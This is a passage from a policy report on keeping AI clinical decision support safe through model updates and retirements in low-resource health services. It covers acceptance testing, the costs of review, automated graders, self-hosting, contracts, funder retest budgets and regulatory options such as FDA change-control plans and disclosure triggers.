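To compare two versions, a team can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where one version was right and the other wrong. In the invented clinic described earlier, the new version gained 90 cases and lost 40. If the versions were equally good, those 130 cases should split roughly in half. The test measures how far the split departs from that:

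(|90 − 40| − 1)² / (90 + 40) = 49² / 130 ≈ 18.5

The new version is clearly better overall. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 18.5 or more would arise by chance in only about 2 of every 100,000 comparisons.

The overall result does not show how the new version performs for small groups of patients. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are infants with danger signs, and the new version corrects one of the old version's errors on these cases but makes six new ones. Its accuracy for these infants has fallen by ten percentage points, but the same formula gives only (5 − 1)² / 7 ≈ 2.3, which is not statistically significant. With so few cases, the test cannot show whether the decline is real or due to chance.

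A team can make danger-sign cases a much larger share of its test set than they are of ordinary visits. If a new version misses 5% of emergencies, the team needs 59 emergency cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. A clinician can also read every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Reading forty cases takes an afternoon, and six mishandled infants are enough for a doctor to see that something may be wrong, without waiting for statistical significance.

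### What a round of testing costs

At the Kenyan trial's price of four cents a consultation, replaying 1,000 cases costs about $40 in model fees for each version. Simple tools cost less. Agweyu and colleagues paid $7.81 for 1,469 visits in their earlier safety study, which used one model call per visit.

Doctors' time costs much more. Two versions produce 2,000 answers, and at five minutes each, a doctor needs about 167 hours to review them, roughly a month of full-time work. The total doubles if two doctors read every answer, as in the study by Mwaniki and colleagues. Rutunda and colleagues paid their evaluators $9.17 per assessment. At that rate, reviewing 2,000 answers once would cost about $18,000. Their evaluators scored each answer on 11 measures, so a simpler safety check should cost less.

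The test set is a smaller expense, and the team can reuse it. At the Rwandan rates, a nurse's check, a linguist's review and a doctor's model answer cost about $7 per question, or $2,100 for 300 questions. Training, phones and software would add to that.

A small team can save most of the reviewing time by reading only the cases where the two versions give different advice. If both versions recommend the same drug, dose and urgency, the new one can't have introduced an error in those respects, though both may be wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 cases differed, a doctor would need 50 hours to read the 600 answers. Software can compare colours and doses fairly reliably, but it can miss a change in free text, so the doctor should also read a random sample of the cases that seem unchanged.

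### Using a model to grade the answers

Having a language model grade the answers also saves doctors' time. Commey estimates that this costs $10 to $50 per 1,000 answers, compared with $1,000 or more when people grade them.

The first automated grader that Jha and colleagues built agreed with their experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down honest admissions of uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked advice from India's guidelines as wrong. A service that relied on such a grader could choose a model because that model ignored national policy. The team improved the grader by giving it the guideline passages and asking whether they supported the answer. They still used it mainly to compare versions during development and left the final safety assessment to clinicians.

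Overall agreement can be misleading. Ren compared several graders with physicians who had judged whether answers met particular criteria.

| Grader | Overall agreement with physicians | Share of met criteria it rejected | Share of unmet criteria it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 4% | 55% |
| Nemotron 253B | 87% | 7% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% | 19% | 31% |
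| GPT-5 | 72% | 30% | 18% |
| Says "met" every time | 85% | 0% | 100% |

A grader that approved everything would have agreed with the physicians 85% of the time, because most answers met most criteria. Llama 4 Maverick had the best overall agreement but approved more than half of what the physicians failed. The last column matters most for a safety check.

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which still passed about a third of the cases it should have failed. Because it is an open-weight model, a team can keep a copy and use the same grader for years. Penda cannot do that with the two OpenAI graders from its 2025 study, both of which OpenAI is also retiring. But gpt-oss-120b failed Ren's checks for a different task, detecting claims that the source documents did not support. A team therefore has to compare its grader's judgements with doctors' judgements on each task it wants to automate.

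### Trying the new model on real visits

Test cases are tidier than real notes, so the next step is shadow mode, in which the new model runs on real visits and the software logs its answers without showing them to staff. In the 2025 study, AI Consult ran in the background for the clinicians who could not see its alerts, so Penda's software can already do this. At 1,000 visits a day and four cents a visit, two weeks in shadow mode would cover 14,000 visits and cost about $560.

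Shadow mode shows how fast the new model is under load, how often its output has the wrong format and how many red alerts it would raise, but not how clinicians would respond to those alerts. Many of the notes will already reflect the old model's advice. If the new model comes from another company, the deployer needs permission to send patients' notes to that company.

Running a hidden model also raises an ethical problem, because it will sometimes detect a real danger that everyone else has missed, as AI Consult may have done for the young adult with chest pain who died during the 2025 study. Before running the model, the team should decide who reads its hidden red alerts, how soon, and when to call a patient back.

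In a staged rollout, a few clinicians start using the new model while the rest keep the old one. Agweyu and colleagues had an independent safety board review their trial after the first 1,000 patients, with the power to recommend stopping it. A small network could similarly pause after 1,000 visits so that a senior doctor can check the alerts and incident reports. It should also tell staff which kinds of case the new version handles worse. Telling them might shorten the relearning that Bansal and colleagues saw in their game, although they did not test this.

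A staged rollout will catch frequent problems, such as alerts that staff find useless, but probably not a small effect on patients. To detect a rise in treatment failures from 2.0% to 2.5%, a network would need about 14,000 patients in each group and would have to phone them all. The team may need to go back to the old model, so it should finish the rollout several weeks before that model's retirement date.

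### Alarms, standby models and paper

After the switch, a deployer needs a way to notice undisclosed changes. The monitoring methods of Chauvin and colleagues cost no more than a few dollars a year per model, on services that support them. A clinic can also track figures from its own logs, such as the share of red alerts, the average length of an answer and the number of format errors. These figures also vary with the season and with staff changes, so the clinic should assign someone to respond to alarms by rerunning the acceptance test before blaming the provider.

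A second provider protects against outages and sudden withdrawals. There is fairly strong evidence that a good substitute exists, at least for models of similar quality. In Rwanda, experts gave Google's Gemini 2 an average of 4.49 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.48. But Ren's results show that a prompt that suits one model can make another dangerous, so the standby needs its own prompt and acceptance test, and a new test whenever its model changes. This nearly doubles the testing work. If a deployer skips the tests and its software switches providers automatically, patients get an untested model, just as they would if the host redirected the request.

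A standby is probably worth that effort for a night-time chatbot with no staff to take over, but not for Penda.

Simple rules can cover part of the gap when a model is retired, because they keep working the same way. Before it used language models, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its record system. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda was making other quality improvements at the same time. Penda later moved to language models because the trees could not handle the full variety of patients.

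The Indian chatbot has a similar layer. Before it calls GPT-4 Turbo, its software looks for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" that do not come right after a word like "no". If it finds one, it sends a message that experts wrote in advance. A small matching program then looks for less direct descriptions of the same symptoms. This layer would still work without the language model, although the matching program needs an English translation of the question. It is unclear how well the layer would do alone, because the 86.7% figure also counts emergencies that the language model caught later.

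The cheapest fallback is a printed chart of danger signs and doses, with a phone number for a senior clinician. Staff may forget how to work that way, so a clinic could switch the tool off for an afternoon a few times a year to test whether the fallback works.

### Self-hosting an open-weight model

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on machines it controls can keep the same version for as long as it likes, because the provider cannot withdraw a copy the deployer has already downloaded. The same applies to fine-tuned versions, so a ministry that trained an open-weight model on its 5,000 Chichewa questions would keep the result.

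Fixing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. Ren found that answers from a tablet's graphics chip got worse once the text passed about 5,000 tokens, because the chip calculated at lower precision. Ren also warns that the same weights might give different results on another phone. A self-hosting team therefore also has to keep the software, the settings and preferably the hardware unchanged. MAM-AI identifies its models and guideline files by checksums, codes that change if a file changes.

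The hardware for self-hosting ranges from a laptop to an expensive server. *Aletheia* runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that a small model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory matched a leading hosted model at extracting facts from radiology reports. A Belgian university hospital spent about $400,000 on a server for the largest open-weight models, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*.

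Penda's model fees come to about $14,600 a year, at 1,000 visits a day and four cents a visit. The Belgian server would cost as much as 27 years of those fees, before electricity, backup power and an engineer's salary. A smaller server would be much cheaper, but a network of Penda's size is still unlikely to save money by self-hosting, so the reason to do it would be control over the model.

Small models also give worse answers. In Ren's tests on the Kenyan cases, the grader judged 26% of answers from a model with 2 billion parameters harmful or potentially harmful, compared with 16% from one with 4 billion and 6% to 9% from models with 26 to 33 billion. Beyond about 30 billion, the answers stopped improving. A clinic therefore doesn't need the largest open-weight model, but it does need more powerful hardware than a phone or an ordinary laptop. Mobile devices can also be too slow. MAM-AI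 took about 43 seconds to answer on the main processor of an expensive tablet, while Penda needs a response in about three seconds.

Larger open-weight models perform closer to the commercial ones. Mwaniki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma scored well above Kenyan clinicians on written cases in English and not far below OpenAI's o3. They accessed both models through a hosting service, so the study did not test running them in a clinic. In the Chinese ultrasound study, Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between open-weight and proprietary models on four of seven tasks, but the open-weight models did worse on the other three. For example, using a single type of scan, they put lesions in the right risk category 41% of the time, compared with 49% for the proprietary models.

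Local languages are a greater problem. Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, while GPT-4o and Gemini gave answers only slightly worse than their English ones. Jha and colleagues chose GPT-4 Turbo partly because the open models they tried were weaker across languages. Ren withdrew MAM-AI's Swahili prompt because nobody had tested it.

A frozen model also keeps its faults. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can be consistently wrong, which is more dangerous where few clinicians are available to check it. A provider that finds a dangerous error can correct the version it serves to everyone, but a hospital with its own copy has to hear about the problem, then install and test a corrected model. The software around the model also needs security updates. *Secure On-Premise Deployment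 of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), from a German hospital that runs its own service for more than 10,000 employees, stresses that local hardware does not by itself keep patients' data safe.

A deployer can avoid some of these burdens by keeping its own copy of the weights but renting the machines. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, does something close to this for PROMPTS, a messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. It trained Meta's Llama 3 to understand Swahili, and then on more than a million health questions and answers. AWS's *Jacaranda Health case study* reports that the service runs on Amazon's cloud and receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, and that the model can respond to 70% of them. Staff handle urgent clinical questions. AI4D, an AI-for-development programme, puts the volume lower, at over 5,000 messages a day, and says the service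 has reached three million mothers.

PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother, according to the Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*. Kenyan counties pay a tenth of that and philanthropy pays the rest, so the service still depends on donors even though it controls its model. Jacaranda aimed to cut the cost to $1.50 in 2026, partly through cheaper computing. These figures come from Jacaranda's supplier and supporters, and none of them measures how often the model's answers are safe. PROMPTS is still an example of a non-profit in a low-resource setting running a large health service on a model that no provider can retire.

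Jacaranda Health also offers its Swahili model, UlizaLlama, to other organisations, and says that small teams can run it on their own servers. A single clinic would still have to find an engineer and pay for a machine that sits idle at night. A district or a ministry could spread those costs over many clinics.

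## Safeguards that need others: contracts, funders and regulators

A deployer can pin its model, test successors and keep a paper fallback, but it cannot make OpenAI run GPT-4o for another six months, find out what a host has changed in its filters, or keep paying doctors to grade answers after a grant ends. These things depend on suppliers, funders and regulators. No study has measured whether contracts, grant conditions or rules protect patients from a model change, so the best available test is to consider what each would have changed in past events.

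### What a contract could add

Most deployers buy access on the provider's standard terms, which the provider can change. A negotiated contract could hold the provider to fixed terms. The clauses below are illustrative, and the last two columns are estimates because large customers seldom publish the terms they have agreed with AI companies.

| Clause | What it would require | What a small deployer could probably get | What a ministry or joint buyer might get |
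|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months before retirement, or less for a stated safety reason | The provider's published period, and a vendor that forwards notices within two days | A fixed period that the provider cannot shorten later |
| Overlap | Old and new models available together for six months | Whatever the provider's dates allow | Reserved capacity for the old model |
| Change log | A dated entry for each change to weights, filters, hidden instructions or routing | The vendor's log of its own changes, with the snapshot behind each answer | The provider's log, perhaps in confidence |
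| Permission to test | The right to run clinical tests and share the results | Written confirmation that its own tests are allowed | The right for a named university to test and publish |
| Data export | Prompts, logs, test cases and training examples in a usable format | All of these, from the vendor | The same |
| Exit | Help with the move, and service until it is complete | A few months' help from the vendor | Continued access until a successor passes its test |

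The time when the old and new models are both available may matter more than the length of notice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, the recommended successor to GPT-4o, on 22 September 2026 and will retire GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, so deployers have 114 days to compare the two. Announcing the retirement a year ahead would not have given them more time to test the successor.

Penda has almost no bargaining power with OpenAI because it pays only about $14,600 a year in model fees. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, so Penda could probably recover no more than that if OpenAI broke a promise. A lawsuit in the United States would cost more than it could recover. A clinic therefore benefits more from a clause requiring the supplier to keep the old model running than from a right to damages.

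A small deployer can ask more of its software vendor, which may value its business. If both operate in the same country, a local court can enforce the contract, including the vendor's duty to forward model retirement notices.

Clinics would gain only limited bargaining power by buying together. A thousand clinics that used AI Consult as much as Penda's do would pay about $900,000 a year in total, a small account for OpenAI. A ministry or a United Nations agency has another source of bargaining power, because it can decide which company's model enters a national health system. Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have pooled their vaccine orders through the Pan American Health Organization since the 1970s. Health tools are harder to pool than vaccines because each country needs its own prompt and guidelines. But every country would want much the same notice period and right to test,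 so buyers could negotiate those terms together.

A large buyer can also insist on arbitration. Courts in Kenya and the United States enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Arbitration is expensive, so it is realistic for a ministry but not for a clinic.

### The terms of Horizon 1000

OpenAI and the Gates Foundation already have a large joint programme for African clinics. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their communities by 2028. The programme starts in Rwanda, and Cullinan's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that the partners describe it as a pilot.

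The announcement does not mention model versions, notice, retirement or access after 2028. The partners may have settled these points in unpublished agreements. Model retirement will probably become an issue before the programme ends, because recent OpenAI models have lasted about 12 to 26 months.

The Gates Foundation is in a stronger position than any clinic to ask for better terms, because OpenAI is its partner as well as its supplier. It could ask OpenAI to keep each model running for the programme's clinics until a successor has passed a test that the health ministry accepts. OpenAI would have to pay to run a model that few other customers still used. It already offers reserved capacity to some customers after a shutdown date, so the request is technically reasonable.

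### Who pays for the second test

Funders have begun to pay for initial tests of AI tools. In February 2026 the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation invited proposals through a joint initiative, Evidence for AI in Health. *Evaluating AI-Enabled Decision Support Tools for Frontline Workers* (2026) offers up to $1 million for studies of 3 to 12 months and up to $3 million for studies of 12 to 24 months. At least 80% of the money must go to organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, where the lead applicant must also be based.

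The call covers safety, cost, fairness, staff trust and patients' health, but does not list retesting after a model change among the things to measure. The money may pay for running a tool only as far as the evaluation requires, so a deployer whose model is retired a year after the study would need another source of funding. The model could also be retired during a two-year study.

The initiative also excludes patient-facing tools and chatbots that are not part of health workers' routines. It is reasonable to start with tools that a clinician supervises, but a chatbot that runs at night with no staff on duty needs retesting more than AI Consult does, because nobody is there to catch a new version's errors.

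A funder could close much of this gap by setting aside part of each grant. Five per cent of a $1 million grant is $50,000, enough for nearly three rounds of the earlier review, in which doctors grade 2,000 answers for about $18,000. The funder could release the money when the provider announces a retirement, even if the project has ended. It could also require every grantee to report the exact snapshot it tested, which costs almost nothing and would have removed the doubt about Penda's trial.

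Sharing reviews would cut the cost further. If 1,000 clinics belonged to networks of Penda's size and each network ran its own review, the total would exceed $1.1 million for every model change. A single shared review would cost about $18,000, or $18 a clinic.

A single test set would not suit every country, because languages and treatment guidelines differ. Suppose a shared centre prepared 300 questions for each of ten countries. At the Rwandan study's rates, the questions would cost about $21,000 to write, and doctors would charge about $55,000 to grade two models' answers. Salaries and software would add to that, but the total would still be small beside current spending on AI. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

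Neither Horizon 1000's announcement nor the call for proposals sets up such a centre. Material for its tests already exists, including thousands of questions and scenarios from health workers in Rwanda and Kenya. A centre would also need to be independent of the companies it tests. OpenAI sponsors Horizon 1000, so a test centre inside that programme would be evaluating one of its funders.

Even with money for retesting, a ministry short of nurses may reasonably decide that its doctors have more urgent work than grading chatbot answers. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

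### How a change control plan works

Regulators of medical devices have long dealt with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the process, which for a company that sells a tool like AI Consult as a medical device would run as follows:

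1. The company writes a plan. It describes each change it intends to make, sets out how it will test the change and what pass marks the new version must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks.
2. It submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA reviews every change in the plan and authorises the plan along with the device.
3. When the company makes one of these changes, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. It records the change, updates the device's labelling and tells users.
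4. If the new version fails, or the change was not in the plan, the company will probably need a new authorisation before it can release that version. The FDA can go to court or seize devices if a company departs from its plan.

This is close to the acceptance test a careful deployer would run anyway, with the pass marks fixed in advance so nobody can lower them when a favoured model falls short.

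The plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when its product changes. The FDA asks for a small number of specific changes "that the manufacturer intends to implement". A company can plan to retrain its own model on new X-rays, but it cannot describe in detail a successor to GPT-4o that OpenAI has not yet built. It could perhaps list "replace the language model" as a change and set the tests in advance.

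Even then, the provider's timetable would undermine the plan. Under the FDA's rules, a company may always decide not to make a planned change, but it cannot keep using a model that the provider has retired. If the provider changes the model without disclosing it, the third step never begins, because the company does not know about the change.

Congress let the FDA authorise predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but the guidance on how to write them is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices had no such plans between 2023 and 2025.

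### What the FDA is asking about rented models

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper has no legal force, and Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The deadline for comments was 19 October (FDA, 2026).

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and assess changes to a model they did not build. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). However, the developer may control the model's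 refusals, output format and versions, and the manufacturer may have little information about them, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

Under one proposal, a company such as OpenAI could submit a confidential file to the FDA, and device makers could refer to it in their applications without seeing its contents. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the file could include the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

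Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has proposed rerunning a device's tests every night to catch unannounced changes. At four cents a case, 300 cases a night would cost about $4,400 a year, or 30% of what Penda spends on its model. Nightly tests would quickly catch a complete change of model, but they could easily have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 in its early weeks, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. Only two or three of the 300 answers would have come from those servers, too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

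None of this directly protects a patient in Nairobi, because the FDA regulates devices sold in the United States. But it could help indirectly, because if OpenAI had to maintain a notice system for American device makers, it could extend that system to other health customers at little cost.

### European, global and national rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep their documentation current and to give businesses that build on these models the information they need to understand the models' abilities and limits. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, by which time GPT-4o will have been retired.

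The Act is less clear about when a change matters. Abraham and Bucknall find that such rules often use words like "material" or "substantial" without defining when a company must disclose a change or test again. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, which mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new hidden instruction requires no training, so it would not reach that threshold even if it changed the advice on fever.

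The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems will cover many AI medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. A clinic in Kenya that treats Kenyan patients has no clear claim under the Act. The clinic may still benefit if companies find it easiest to publish the same documents for everyone.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include chatbots that also read images, is global but voluntary. It recommends that governments have an agency assess models meant for health care, as resources permit, and that they require independent audits of widely used models after release. Few low-income countries have staff for such audits, so the guidance is more useful as a text for ministries to cite in tenders.

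India and Kenya have laws that could cover some health tools, though neither was written with rented language models in mind. India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 require a manufacturer to get approval before a major change, such as a new design that affects performance, and to report minor ones. The categories, which include changes of material and sterilisation method, suit physical products, so a deployer could argue that a new GPT snapshot is either major or minor. Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 created a Digital Health Agency and deals mainly with health data and the national information system. Regulators in both countries would find it much easier to act against a local deployer than against OpenAI.

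A ministry could still help by requiring deployers to store the model version with every answer and to include it in reports of serious incidents. If a model update harmed patients at several clinics, these records might reveal the pattern. In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, which is about consumer health chatbots, Liu and Liu (2026) also call for systems to report harmful events and suggest that insurers pay only for tools that meet minimum safety requirements. Rwanda's insurance scheme, which paid for Babyl's consultations, could have set such a condition without a new law. The drawback is that the deployer bears the cost, although it has the least control over the model.

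### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty for the provider. The thresholds would still have to be negotiated. The last column applies their idea to health tools.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | Health example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | The model starts refusing most questions about drug doses |
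| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the model's documentation | The model stops returning the colour in the required format |
| Component | A change to hidden instructions, filters, document search, routing or similar parts | Log the change publicly within a fixed time | The company removes a malaria guideline from the search index |

The component trigger would help clinics most, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a change in behaviour. If a dated entry showed that a filter changed on Tuesday, Penda would know to rerun its tests on Wednesday. The trigger also covers the parts of the service that can change despite pinning.

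Outsiders would still need permission to test models. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who do so in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Terms of service and automated blocks hindered Gorijavolu and colleagues' own tests of health chatbots, and they ask for similar protection. They compare their position to that of security researchers before companies agreed not to take legal action against people who reported flaws responsibly.

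In poor countries, a ban on commercial aims could exclude a software vendor that tests models for its clinics, or even a social enterprise like Penda if it published its results. Protection from lawsuits is incomplete if the provider can still close the tester's account. A university in Kampala would need guaranteed continued access, which a European or American law might not provide. A contract clause that names the university as a permitted tester would be quicker to obtain.

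### Gaming, cost and delayed fixes

Providers could game the thresholds. A company that knows the test prompts can keep its model's answers to them stable while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, but concede that neither would end the problem. Even without gaming, a provider's test set will probably contain few questions in Chichewa, so the model could get much worse for health services that use the language without crossing a threshold. Ministries could contribute their own secret test questions, which is another use for a shared test centre.

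Disclosure also costs money, because providers would have to keep logs, run more evaluations and face more audits. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist. A provider might log hundreds of small changes a month, and a clinic with no engineer would soon stop reading them. The log would need a filter, such as a label for changes that may affect medical answers. Someone would have to decide which changes qualify, and a provider might leave the label off to avoid questions.

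The most serious objection is that rules on change could delay safety fixes. This is a strong reason not to freeze models or require approval before every change. It hardly applies to the component trigger, under which a company must report a change within a fixed time but can make the change first. The company could also withhold details that would help people evade a safety filter, while still disclosing the date of the change and the kind of request affected.

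### Who pays, and who can enforce it

The table compares these measures with known events. None of the events caused documented harm to patients in a low-resource health service.

| Measure | Who pays | Who could enforce it across borders | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for notice and overlap | Provider, which may raise its price | A large buyer, through arbitration | GPT-4o users would have had longer than 92 days |
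| Money for retesting, or a shared test centre | Funder | The funder, by withholding money from a grantee | Clinics using the Nigerian study's model could have tested two replacements in a year |
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer | The FDA, for devices sold in the United States | Nothing for Penda |
| Component disclosure | Provider | The EU or the United States, if either adopted it | Developers would have known when Anthropic shortened Claude Code's answers |
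| Protection for testers | Provider, slightly | Courts where the law applies | Researchers could test with less legal risk |
| National rule on version records | Deployer | Nobody, but it needs only local enforcement | Penda's trial would have identified its snapshot |

Funders can act soonest because they can pay for a retest without a new law or the provider's consent. They cannot make a provider disclose anything, but a foundation that works with OpenAI can request disclosure.

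Most of these measures would not have covered Anthropic's infrastructure faults of August 2025, because Anthropic could not have disclosed or given notice of changes it did not know about. A duty to report faults once discovered would have required Anthropic to tell deployers which weeks of answers to recheck. Anthropic published that information voluntarily, but only clinics that had kept their logs could use it.
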